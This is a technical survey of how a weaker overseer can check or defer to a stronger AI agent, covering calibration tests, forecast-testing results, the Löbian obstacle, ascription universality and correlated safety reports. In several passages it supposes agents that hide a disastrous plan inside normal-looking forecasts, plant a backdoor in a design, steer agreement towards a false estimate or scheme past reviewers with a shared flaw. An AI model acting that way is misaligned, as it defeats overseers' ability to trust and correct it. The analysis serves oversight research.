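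|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

This is indistinguishability where one of the two sources is the real world. If the overseer's tests cannot distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones, its observations give it no grounds to reject the forecasts.

The forecasts may still be far from p*. Suppose half of all plans are certain to cause harm and the rest are certain not to, but no efficient test can tell from a plan's description which kind it is. A forecaster who always says 50% then passes every efficient test. A stronger agent that can recognise the harmful plans, and correctly forecasts 0% or 100% for each plan, also passes. An overseer who has both sets of forecasts can see from the outcomes that the agent's are better, but one who has only the 50% forecasts cannot discover that better ones exist.

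Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for the tests. They describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years:

- No access: the board sees a patient's file and an outcome, either real or simulated.
- Sample access: the board also sees the program's forecast for that patient.
- Oracle access: the board can also ask for forecasts for any other patient, real or invented.
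- Code access: the board can read the program itself.

Passing tests with no access is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and passing tests with sample access is equivalent to multicalibration, up to changes in the tolerances. To check a group S, the overseer can use a test that accepts when a case belongs to S and harm follows. The test's advantage equals the share of cases in S times the error in the average forecast for S. If S makes up 1% of cases, an error of 0.05 gives an advantage of only 0.0005.

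Conversely, every test A defines two groups, the cases where it would accept outcome 1 and the cases where it would accept outcome 0. If the average forecast is within ε/2 of the truth in both groups, A's advantage is at most ε. Recognising whether a case belongs to either group takes about as much computation as running the test, so limiting the overseer's computation limits which groups it can protect.

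Multicalibration requires much stricter tolerances. If forecasts take 20 possible values and every group contains at least 1% of cases, the theorem by Dwork and colleagues guarantees multicalibration within 0.05 only when no test has an advantage above about one in 800,000.

### What asking further questions adds

Oracle access gives an overseer more power only if it can choose its questions after seeing the case. If it chose them beforehand, it could have built the answers into its tests.

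Dwork and colleagues use cliques, sets of points in a network that are all linked to each other, to show how much such questions can add. Counting large cliques appears to be very slow. Every clique of size 10 that contains a given point consists of that point and a clique of size 9 among its neighbours. An overseer could therefore ask the forecaster for the number of 9-cliques among each point's neighbours, add up the answers and divide by 10, since the sum counts each 10-clique once for each of its points. It could check the forecasts for size 9 using those for size 8, and continue down to a size it can count itself. Each test takes little computation, but a forecaster that passes all of them must be able to count the largest cliques. The actual construction uses yes-or-no questions about the counts and tolerates some wrong answers.

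A weak overseer can therefore check some forecasts that it could not have made, but this also means an efficient forecaster may be unable to pass every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues measure a forecaster by the size of the circuit that computes it. For tests of size s with no access or sample access, some forecaster of size about s/ε² always passes, however complicated the world is. If each test can make q queries, the best general bound on the forecaster's size is s times q raised to a power proportional to 1/ε².

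The proof that the dependence on ε must be so steep rests on the unproved assumption that counting cliques of size k takes time n to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of points in the graph. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version under a weaker assumption, that some problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has no efficient randomised algorithm. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those that US courts use, should at least be able to query the program instead of just seeing its past forecasts.

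### Correcting the forecasts

An overseer with enough observed outcomes can repair forecasts that fail its tests:

1. Start with a forecast of 1/2 for every case.
2. Look for a test whose acceptance rates on real and simulated outcomes differ by more than ε.
3. Shift the forecasts by ε in the direction that narrows the gap, without going below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until no test in the class shows such a gap.

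For a test A, the direction is δ(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0). It is +1 where the test accepts only harm, −1 where it accepts only the absence of harm, and 0 where the outcome makes no difference. The gap between the acceptance rates is Δ = E[(p*(x) − p(x)) · δ(x)]. If Δ is greater than ε, changing p(x) to p(x) + εδ(x) lowers the mean squared distance from p* by

2εΔ − ε²E[δ(x)²] ≥ 2ε² − ε² = ε².

If Δ is below −ε, the overseer shifts the forecasts the other way and gets the same result. Clipping the shifted forecasts to between 0 and 1 never moves them farther from p*, which also lies in that range.

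A forecast of 1/2 is never more than 1/2 from the truth, so the mean squared distance starts at 1/4 or less. Each correction reduces it by at least ε², and it cannot become negative, so the procedure stops after at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 100 when ε = 0.05. Dwork and colleagues shift by half the measured gap instead, which guarantees a reduction of at least 3ε²/4 and raises the limit to 133 for the same ε.

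For multiaccuracy, each test picks out a group, and the correction raises or lowers the forecast for every case in it. Suppose a group makes up 40% of cases, and each case in it has a 10% chance of harm. If the forecast is 50%, the gap is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.16. Six corrections of 0.05 lower the forecast to 20%. The gap is then 0.04, which is within the tolerance ε, so the procedure stops, although the forecast is still twice the true rate. A smaller ε would bring the forecast closer, but halving ε quadruples the maximum number of corrections.

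The limit on corrections does not depend on how many tests the class contains or how complicated p* is. However, finding a failing test may take a long time, since the simplest method is to try them all.

An overseer could also start with the agent's forecasts. If the overseer measures the gaps accurately, each correction would still reduce the squared error, so the result would be at least as accurate as the agent's forecasts. If the agent's mean squared distance from p* is 0.01, an overseer with a tolerance of 0.05 would make at most four corrections. The overseer does not need to know how the agent arrived at its forecasts.

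The tests can use only the information in a case's description. If someone later adds a useful measurement to the descriptions, forecasts that passed before may fail. Dwork and colleagues suggest updating the existing forecasts using the richer descriptions and new tests.

### How many outcomes the overseer needs

*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives the number of observed outcomes needed to learn such a forecaster. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a finite class of tests with sample access requires about 1/ε² outcomes, and multicalibration, with its error averaged over forecast values, requires about 1/ε³. At ε = 0.05, these come to about 400 and 8,000 outcomes. No method can succeed with substantially fewer.

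Earlier methods reached these rates only by choosing forecasts partly at random. The best earlier method without randomness needed about 1/ε⁶ outcomes for multicalibration, or 64 million at ε = 0.05. Noarov and Roth object to random forecasts because two identical cases can get different forecasts, which makes audits harder to reproduce.

Fixing a forecaster's random choices in advance can destroy its calibration. In one of Noarov and Roth's examples, two cases are equally common, and the outcome never follows the first and always follows the second. For the first case, the forecaster predicts 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it predicts 2/3 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but if it must choose one of these two forecasts for each case and always give it, its average calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth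 avoid this by restricting the forecasts for frequently observed cases to values near their measured rates before fixing the random choices.

### From forecasts to decisions

Overseers with different priorities may rely on the same forecasts. One who considers a harmful approval 99 times as bad as a needless rejection should reject plans whose forecast chance of harm is above 1%, while one who considers it nine times as bad should set the threshold at 10%. An omnipredictor is a forecaster that works for a whole class of such priorities, expressed as loss functions. For every loss function in the class, someone who acts as if the forecasts were true does almost as well as the best decision rule in a given comparison class.

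Multicalibration produces omnipredictors for a broad class of losses. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, explain the link using simulated outcomes. On these, acting on the forecasts is the best possible policy, because the outcomes follow the forecasts by construction. Suitable calibration keeps the loss from acting on the forecasts within ε of its simulated value, and suitable multiaccuracy does the same for a rival's loss. Therefore

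real loss from the forecasts ≤ simulated loss from the forecasts + ε ≤ simulated loss of the rival + ε ≤ real loss of the rival + 2ε.

The guarantee applies to losses scaled so that the largest is about 1. If a harmful approval loses the overseer 99 units, a tolerance of ε = 0.05 allows an excess loss of about 10 units per plan. The overseer would lose at most 1 unit per plan by rejecting every plan, so the guarantee is useless to them. Reducing the allowed excess loss to 0.1 units per plan requires a tolerance of about 0.0005, for which the limit is about a million corrections.

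Balakrishnan and colleagues extend omniprediction to many groups at once. Their error bound for each group is proportional to 1 over the square root of the group's share of cases, so the bound for a group that makes up 1% of cases is ten times as large as for the whole population.

Good decisions do not imply accurate forecasts. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor can be wrong even about the overall rate. Suppose half of all plans cause harm, but no rival rule can predict which ones noticeably better than chance. A forecaster who says 50% for every plan is then an omnipredictor. Moving a forecast towards the truth cannot make decisions worse for the losses the paper considers, so a forecaster who says 0% for harmless plans and 50% for harmful ones is also an omnipredictor. Its forecasts average 25%, although half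 of the plans cause harm.

An overseer who also wants to use the forecasts to estimate expected harm needs a stronger condition. Loss outcome indistinguishability requires that the difference in loss between acting on the forecasts and following a rival rule be nearly the same for real and simulated outcomes. Casacuberta and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the losses, this requirement is equivalent to a form of calibration combined with multiaccuracy.

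### Apparent randomness

When no efficient test can improve on a forecast of 50%, the outcome looks random to the overseer even if it is fully determined. Complexity theorists measure this apparent randomness with pseudoentropy. An outcome Y has at least k bits of pseudoentropy given the description X if some other outcome Z has at least k bits of real entropy given X and no efficient test can distinguish (X, Y) from (X, Z).

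Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng proved that Y has at least k bits of pseudoentropy exactly when no efficient algorithm can guess Y with probability noticeably above 2⁻ᵏ. This holds when the number of possible outcomes is at most polynomial and entropy is measured by the chance of a correct guess. If the best efficient guess about harm is right 75% of the time, the pseudoentropy is log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits. The overseer then cannot distinguish the outcomes from ones that even a computer with unlimited power could guess only 75% of the time.

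*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) derives this result, and similar ones for other kinds of entropy, from calibrated forecasts. Suppose the forecasts give the more likely outcome an average probability of 75%. Calibration ensures that guessing the more likely outcome is right 75% of the time. No efficient guesser can do noticeably better on the real outcomes, because multiaccuracy makes it do equally well on outcomes simulated from the forecasts, where 75% is the maximum. The same forecasts therefore give both the best efficient prediction and the amount of randomness the overseer perceives.

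A forecaster may have to distinguish between many possible outcomes, such as different kinds of harm. Hu and Vadhan prove that with L possible outcomes, a fully multicalibrated forecaster may need a circuit whose size grows exponentially with L. For the usual kinds of entropy, they reduce the required size to polynomial in L by combining multiaccuracy with a limited form of calibration, which checks forecasts using only a few chosen weightings of the errors.

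### Errors that pass every test

No test's advantage can exceed the average distance between the forecast p(x) and the true probability p*(x). If harm occurs in one case in a million and a forecaster always assigns it probability zero, that distance is one in a million. The forecaster therefore passes every test at ε = 0.05, even if the overseer has unlimited computing power and can read the forecaster's code. A forecaster that predicts 1% when the true rate is 5% also passes, because the distance is only 0.04.

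To distinguish 1% from 5%, the overseer could lower ε to 0.005, which allows up to 10,000 corrections. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 250 billion corrections, and at the general rate of 1/ε² the overseer would need about a trillion outcomes. Counting failures directly would take far fewer outcomes, but still several million, so some researchers try to estimate rare failures from a network's structure instead.

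The tolerance applies to tests of a single outcome, and small gaps can add up over many outcomes, as they do for batches of pseudorandom outputs. Keeping the advantage of every single-outcome test below 0.00005 is enough to keep the advantage of every test of a thousand outcomes below 0.05.

All of these methods require the overseer to observe whether harm occurred. If it rejects every plan with a forecast of 1% or more, it never learns how many of the rejected plans would have been harmless. It could find out by approving a random sample of them, but only if it can tolerate the harm they might cause. Some outcomes take years to appear, and others involve harm the overseer cannot recognise.

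The guarantees also hold only on average across cases. If 10,000 plans each have a 1% forecast of harm, about 100 of them should cause harm, give or take about 10. An agent could give the same 1% forecast to one more plan that it knew was disastrous, and the record would still look normal. The guarantees may also fail if the agent starts proposing different kinds of plans.

### Can an ignorant forecaster pass?

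Economists have studied forecasters who want to appear competent, without assuming that cases come from a fixed distribution. Each day, a forecaster gives a probability for the next outcome and then sees what happens. After a finite number of days, the forecaster passes or fails a test based on this record. The test is meant to separate experts who know the true probabilities from ignorant forecasters who only want to pass.

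A calibration test cannot establish whether a forecaster knows anything about how the outcomes arise. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra constructed a forecaster that has no such knowledge but becomes calibrated on every sequence of outcomes by randomising its forecasts. Lehrer (2001) showed that a forecaster can pass any countable set of calibration tests at once.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended this to all tests that decide in finite time and pass a forecaster who announces the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the outcomes. For every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process has a random strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature first revealed the probabilities it would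 use, the forecaster could announce them and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, the order of play does not matter once both sides can randomise, so the forecaster has a strategy that does equally well without knowing nature's choice.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass. The forecaster must announce a probability for every possible sequence of n outcomes, and passes if it gave the actual sequence a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and raise the benchmark's probabilities for all the others in proportion. It then fails only if the sequence it ruled out occurs, which has about a one in a million chance with 20 yes-or-no outcomes.

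Unlike a test that must pass true forecasts under every possible process, a distinguisher in the sense of Dwork and colleagues has no such requirement. It might, for example, accept less often the more two groups differ in their rate of harm. The forecaster has to make the distinguisher accept outcomes simulated from its forecasts as often as it accepts real outcomes, so neither a high nor a low acceptance rate is good in itself.

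Pomatto shows that tests of experts can work if the overseer knows enough about how outcomes arise. Suppose harm occurs independently each day at the same unknown rate, and the test rejects any forecast of another form. The test compares the probability the expert gave to the observed outcomes with the probability given by a benchmark, which starts with every rate equally likely and updates as outcomes arrive. Over a long enough record, an expert who announces the true rate will almost certainly have given the outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. An ignorant forecaster has to guess a rate, and however it guesses, there are true rates at which it will probably fail. In general, Pomatto proves that such tests exist exactly when some weighted average of the allowed processes differs enough from each of them.

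Limiting the forecaster's computing power also changes the result. Fortnow and Vohra prove in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009) that a test can expose an ignorant forecaster if it has somewhat more running time than the forecaster does. They also construct very fast tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving computationally hard problems.

One of these tests reads the outcomes as a number followed by a list of factors. It fails a forecaster only if the list is the correct prime factorisation and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave that list a probability below ε. A true expert fails with probability less than ε, because a list to which it gives such a low probability rarely appears. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε for every number, since any number might come up. Anyone could then factor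 a number by drawing about 1/ε lists from the forecasts and checking each one. The test itself is fast, because it only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime.

Fortnow and Vohra use the same idea to build a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if it can solve every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These tests help against forecasters with limited computing power, but the agent may have much more. An agent that can factor large numbers might pass the factoring test without knowing anything about how the outcomes arise. With enough computing power, it could carry out the strategy in Sandroni's theorem against any finite test that always passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities.

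## When an overseer may defer to a stronger agent

An overseer defers to an agent when it accepts the agent's conclusion without checking the reasoning behind it. Deference rests on a general claim, such as "whatever this agent decides will be at least as good as doing nothing". The overseer needs grounds for that claim beyond a good record of forecasts, since even an ignorant forecaster may be able to build one.

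Researchers have studied this most precisely for an agent deciding whether to build a more capable successor. The agent is the overseer, and by Vinge's principle it cannot list the successor's actions in advance. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on Vingean reflection, which argues that the overseer must reason about the successor abstractly and reviews work on agents that do so with formal proofs. The encyclopedia entry *Vingean reflection* gives the resulting rule that the overseer should mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The overseer tries to prove "for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe" instead of "the successor will open valve 3, and opening valve 3 is safe." The general proof also covers actions that the overseer would never have thought of.

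### A successor that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a successor for which such a proof looks easy. It works in three steps:

1. An untrusted program, the suggester, proposes an action together with a formal proof.
2. A simple checker tests whether the proof shows, in a fixed theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as a default action, such as doing nothing.
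3. The successor takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action if it is not.

Even if the suggester is far too complicated to understand, anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can conclude that the successor's choices are at least as good as the default, by the utility measure used in the proofs. The design resembles the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 as a system that rewrites its own code when it finds a suitable proof (*The Self-Improvement Problem*, 2026).

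Suppose now that the overseer has the same design and wants to build this successor. It must prove in T that the successor will do at least as well as the default. The natural argument is that the successor either takes the default action or has found a proof in T that its action is at least as good. In the latter case the action really is at least as good, because whatever T proves is true. This last step relies on the following principle, where φ is the statement that the action is at least as good as the default:

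if T proves φ, then φ.

By Löb's theorem (1955), a theory T can prove the principle "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T also proves φ. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the principle for every φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory like T can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves the principle for φ, and let T* be T with "not φ" as an extra axiom. T* proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. "T does not prove φ" is equivalent to "T* is consistent", so T* proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T makes it inconsistent, T proves φ.

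An overseer that assumed the principle for every action could therefore prove that every action, even the worst, is at least as good as the default. If it uses only a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, it avoids this result but cannot use the argument to justify even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

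The obstacle applies only to trusting proofs the overseer has not seen. If the agent provides a proof of φ in T and the overseer checks it, the overseer has itself proved φ and does not need the principle.

### Why blanket trust would be dangerous

Fallenstein and Soares show with a simple example that an agent can trust its later self too much even without formal proofs. The agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. It can press the button now or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will be pressed anyway, and concludes that waiting is fine. The agent reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. An earlier system that used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle ran into almost the same paradox.

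An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The same obstacle keeps it from approving a harmless successor and from procrastinating. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a successful theory must avoid both the rejection of harmless successors and procrastination. They add that the known results cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good-enough outcome.

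One partial repair uses a chain of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory be the previous one plus the principle that whatever the previous one proves is true. An overseer that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another this way. Each successor also uses a weaker theory than its predecessor, whereas an overseer usually wants to rely on an agent that can prove more than the overseer can.

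Another repair reverses the order for a restricted class of statements. There is an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, and each theory proves that the next one is right about any claim it proves of the form "for every time t, ψ(t)", where a computer can check ψ(t) for any given t. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" can serve as ψ(t) if the environment is computable. An overseer can then approve an unlimited series of successors. The claim that the button will eventually be pressed does not have this form, so this result does not support the argument for waiting.

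Many safety guarantees have the required form. But to use the result, the overseer needs mathematical definitions of the environment and of harm, and the successor must act only on proofs about them. Fallenstein and Soares do not expect real agents to reason about the physical world in this way, though they think agents may use formal proofs to check their successors' code.

The overseer can also trust a theory by making an assumption stronger than that theory. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) assumed that a large cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set, exists. This let them add the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" to HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes instead that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof. The overseer would then check each change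 as it arrives rather than trust all future changes in advance.

### Trust in one's own later beliefs

Löb's theorem concerns proof and does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong in *Understanding Trust* and look for positive results. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. They prove that an agent that settles its whole policy in a single calculation has no reason to modify itself if the environment rewards only outward behaviour. But such an agent leaves its later self nothing to work out, so we can learn little about deference from this result.

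Their first theorem requires the assumption that, when an agent chooses each action separately, its choices will not work against each other. Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

Logical induction, which treats probabilities as market prices, yields a form of self-trust without such an assumption. The standard of self-trust for ordinary probabilities is the reflection principle, which Spohn (2023) states for intervals. Today's probability for a claim, given that tomorrow's will lie in a certain interval, should lie in that interval too.

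Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors. Let φₙ be the claim considered on day n, and let f(n) be a much later day, such as day 2ⁿ. Choose a threshold pₙ and a small margin δₙ. The weight w is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, is 1 if that price exceeds pₙ by at least δₙ, and rises in a straight line in between. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and Eₙ for the expectation implied by the prices on day n. The self-trust theorem is

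Eₙ[1(φₙ) · w] ≥ pₙ · Eₙ[w] − (an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows).

Suppose φₙ is "this program produces no forbidden output on input n" and the threshold is 0.9. If the overseer expects w to be 0.4, it must expect the product of w and 1(φₙ) to be at least about 0.36. Dividing 0.36 by 0.4 gives 0.9. So if the overseer supposes that it will later be at least 90% confident in φₙ, it is already about 90% confident in φₙ, even though it does not know the result of the later calculation.

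The gradual weight serves the same purpose as the rule that traders' orders must change continuously with the price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day f(n) is at most 0.5. If that price is above 0.5, the sentence is false, so it would be a mistake to trust every price above a sharp cut-off. With the gradual weight, a price barely above the threshold has almost no influence.

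The theorem restores trust in a later stage of the same reasoner, which receives the same stream of theorems but has had more time. It does not extend to a different agent, even a much more capable one, unless the overseer has some other reason to believe that its own probabilities would come to match the agent's. The theorem also concerns only beliefs, so it does not show that a later self will act well on what it knows.

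The theorem also doesn't restore certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that on day n a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the claim that its underlying theory has no proof of a contradiction in, for example, 2ⁿ or fewer characters. But the probability it gives to the theory having no contradiction at all converges to a value below 1. The inequality is also uninformative on a day when the overseer expects w to be only 0.001 and the error is 0.001 too.

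### An overseer that knows what the agent knows

An overseer that already knew everything the agent knew would not have to defer to it. Paul Christiano tries to define this condition in *Towards formalizing universality*. He writes C for the agent's computation, A for an overseer that answers questions (such as a person with AI assistants), and E for the expectations of a third party, such as the developer who has to decide whether to rely on A.

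The developer finds out what A believes by asking it. This would not work for C, which may not answer questions or may answer them dishonestly, so Christiano considers several ways to attribute beliefs to a computation. One could treat C's outputs as encoded answers. If C plays chess, for example, one could assume it is trying to win and work out which beliefs would explain its moves. One could also ask which facts C's output depends on.

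Let E_A and E_C be the expectations of the overseer and those ascribed to the agent. The overseer epistemically dominates the agent, from the developer's point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ].

Suppose the developer learns that overseer A's estimate of X is about x and agent C's is about y. The right-hand side of the equation is then about x, so the developer should also estimate X at about x, whatever y is. The developer should therefore adopt the overseer's beliefs in place of both the agent's and their own. The equation holds only if the developer thinks A has already taken account of everything useful in C's beliefs. A family of overseers is ascription universal if, for every computation C, the member built for C dominates C under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs.

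### Does the program know that 113327 is prime?

Christiano uses an example to show how a program's output can depend on a fact. The program outputs 1 on the input 113327 but would have output 0 if that number had been composite. He concludes that the program "knows" the number is prime.

Suppose the program tries to divide 113,327 by each of the 67 primes below 337. These are enough, since the number's square root is less than 337. None of them divides it, so the program outputs 1. A program that outputs 1 on every input gives the same answer, but it would do so for a composite number too, so there is no reason to ascribe to it the belief that 113,327 is prime. If a program tries only 2, 3, 5 and 7, one could ascribe to it a belief of 38%, since about 38% of the numbers around this size that pass its test are prime.

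Suppose the overseer has tried only those four primes and therefore gives a 38% probability that the number is prime. The developer reads C's code, sees that it tries all 67 primes, and learns that it output 1. If X is 1 when the number is prime and 0 otherwise, E[X | Φ] is 1 while E[E_A[X] | Φ] is 0.38, so the overseer does not dominate C. To dominate C, the overseer would have to carry out the remaining divisions or understand what C's output implies. The overseer does dominate the program that always outputs 1, at least on this question, because that program's output gives the developer no reason to move from 38%.

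The two programs produce the same output, so dominance depends on how a belief was formed as well as on the belief itself. The example also exposes a gap in the definition. It involves supposing that 113327 is composite, which is impossible because the number is prime, and Christiano is not sure that anyone can make such a supposition precise.

If an overseer dominated the agent, the problem of informed oversight would largely disappear. In a discussion under the post, Christiano considers an agent that proposes a computer design with a backdoor. If the backdoor will work and the agent knows it, the overseer knows it too and can reject the design. This guarantees only that the developer has no reason to expect the trick to succeed. It may still succeed by luck, for instance if the agent relies on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true.

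### Objections to ascription universality

A commenter on the post had argued elsewhere that one cannot deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even by favouring simple explanations. He thought the same problem affected beliefs, so the interpreter would be prescribing them rather than discovering them. Christiano requires the overseer to compete with every reasonable ascription of beliefs, without assuming that a computation has one true set. Adding strange ascriptions does little harm. For example, someone could say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what pleases God, but the overseer could easily dominate those beliefs because the program has done no work that would make them accurate.

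This reply leaves open which ascriptions are reasonable. Christiano's guideline is that the procedure for ascribing beliefs must not do the difficult computation. A procedure that tested 113327 for primality and then credited the result to a program that always outputs 1 would violate this guideline. He calls the lack of a precise rule the biggest source of informality in the definition. With too strict a rule, the overseer may miss something the agent really knows, and with too loose a rule, no overseer can meet the standard.

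Reasoning that works but that people do not understand is a harder problem. In one of Christiano's examples, a search finds a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise. The program finds the large table of numbers that maximises a certain quantity under certain constraints, then reads its forecast from one cell. The other cells may encode accurate beliefs about the world, but the program does not label them. An argument for why the method works may be much harder to find than the method itself, or may not exist.

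Christiano hopes that the overseer could use the table's success to learn how to read it. The overseer would look for a correspondence between cells and facts that explains both the constraints and the accurate forecasts. If one explanation for both were simpler than two separate ones, that would be evidence that the correspondence is real. He calls this argument very speculative. He is less worried about an agent that designs another agent for good reasons, because an overseer that dominates the designer would understand those reasons.

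The definition also depends on what the developer knows. A commenter pointed out that if the developer has just thought of a random number, an overseer who does not know it fails the test. Christiano accepts that a universal overseer must know every fact the developer knows, and he hopes a better definition will remove this requirement. He also doubts any of the practical systems he proposes would be universal without further ideas. Ascription universality is therefore a requirement for overseers that no existing method is known to meet.

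### Exchanging estimates until they agree

An overseer may be able to learn from an agent's estimates without knowing all the evidence behind them. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational agents with the same prior probabilities cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. An agent that hears a surprising estimate can work out what the other must have seen.

Suppose a plan can be in one of four equally likely states, and it causes harm in states 1 and 4. The overseer can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, while the agent can tell only whether it is state 4. Each knows what the other can distinguish. If the true state is 1, the exchange goes as follows:

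1. The overseer gives a 50% chance of harm. It would have done so in any state, so the agent learns nothing.
2. The agent gives a chance of one in three, which tells the overseer that the state is not 4.
3. The overseer gives 50% again. In state 3 it would now have given 0%, so the agent can rule out state 3.
4. The agent also gives 50%, and the two agree.

The overseer and the agent can agree without having pooled all they know. If the agent could instead tell odd states from even ones, both would immediately put the probability of harm at 50% and have nothing more to discuss. Yet their combined information would identify state 1, in which harm is certain.

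*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how long such exchanges take when the agents start with different priors. There are N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives, each of which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of up to D states. For every objective, every two agents must reach estimates that differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

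Nayebi's method has two stages. The agents exchange estimates until what they have learned is compatible with some common prior, and then they adopt that prior and continue until they agree. The number of messages is at most proportional to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two agents and one objective, this is proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²). If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a plan, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which makes the first term too large to be practical. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who start with the same prior need a number of messages proportional to only 1/(δε²), regardless of D. Most of the messages are therefore needed because the priors differ, and an overseer and an AI system have little reason to share one.

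*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) adds lower bounds. With M objectives and N agents, every method needs a number of bits at least proportional to MN² log(1/ε) in the worst case, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. For 1,000 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, this is about 660,000 bits before multiplying by an unknown constant, which is smaller than many photograph files. The general bound becomes a serious obstacle only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values.

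A stronger lower bound, proportional to MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), applies to methods that first build a common prior and let each message bit change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. Here ν measures the distance between the agents' priors. No such method can avoid the dependence on D.

These results assume that every agent can calculate its expectations exactly. Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, who can only evaluate individual states and draw samples from each other's priors. Their messages also contain noise. These agents still reach agreement with high probability, but the bound on the time they need now grows exponentially with D.

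The bound grows further if the conversation must be indistinguishable to any outside test, within a chosen tolerance, from one between ideal reasoners. For two agents with a common prior, one objective, and ε, δ and this tolerance all equal to 1/2, Nayebi's bound has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one method and does not prove that agreement must take that long. A separate lower bound covers every method of the same sampling type. If two priors differ only on rare states, the agents may need a number of samples proportional to 1/ν to notice. Nayebi constructs a case in which this number grows as eᴰ, which is about 10⁴³ samples for 100 states. He therefore recommends that overseers focus on the states that matter for safety.

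The agents in this model also report their real estimates, apart from the noise. An agent trying to mislead the overseer could choose messages that converge on a false estimate, so an overseer that relies on agreement needs separate evidence that the agent is honest.

### When many reports come from similar agents

Deferring to many agents may be less safe than it seems, because their evidence can share the same mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* examines a plan in which AI agents help assess their successors. Agent 0 provides evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective), Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. In one example, an agent writes ten research papers that each support the safety of the next agent. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption about how agents behave, the risk is much higher than it would be if the results were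 independent.

Suppose the overseer initially gives a 50% chance that the successor is unsafe. A safe successor always gets a favourable report, and an unsafe one gets a favourable report half the time. If the reports are independent, the chance that an unsafe successor gets ten favourable reports out of ten is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After ten favourable reports, the probability that the successor is unsafe therefore falls to 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

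Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the agents share a flaw that makes every report favourable. Otherwise, each report independently misses an unsafe successor with probability 4/9. A single report is exactly as reliable as before, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5. But the chance that all ten reports miss an unsafe successor is now

0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1003,

and the probability that the successor is unsafe falls only to 0.1003/1.1003, or about 9.1%. This is more than 90 times the figure for independent reports. The ten reports are worth little more than three independent ones, and even a million more would leave the probability at about 9.1%. One further favourable report from a source without the shared flaw, which also misses half of all unsafe successors, would lower it to about 4.8%.

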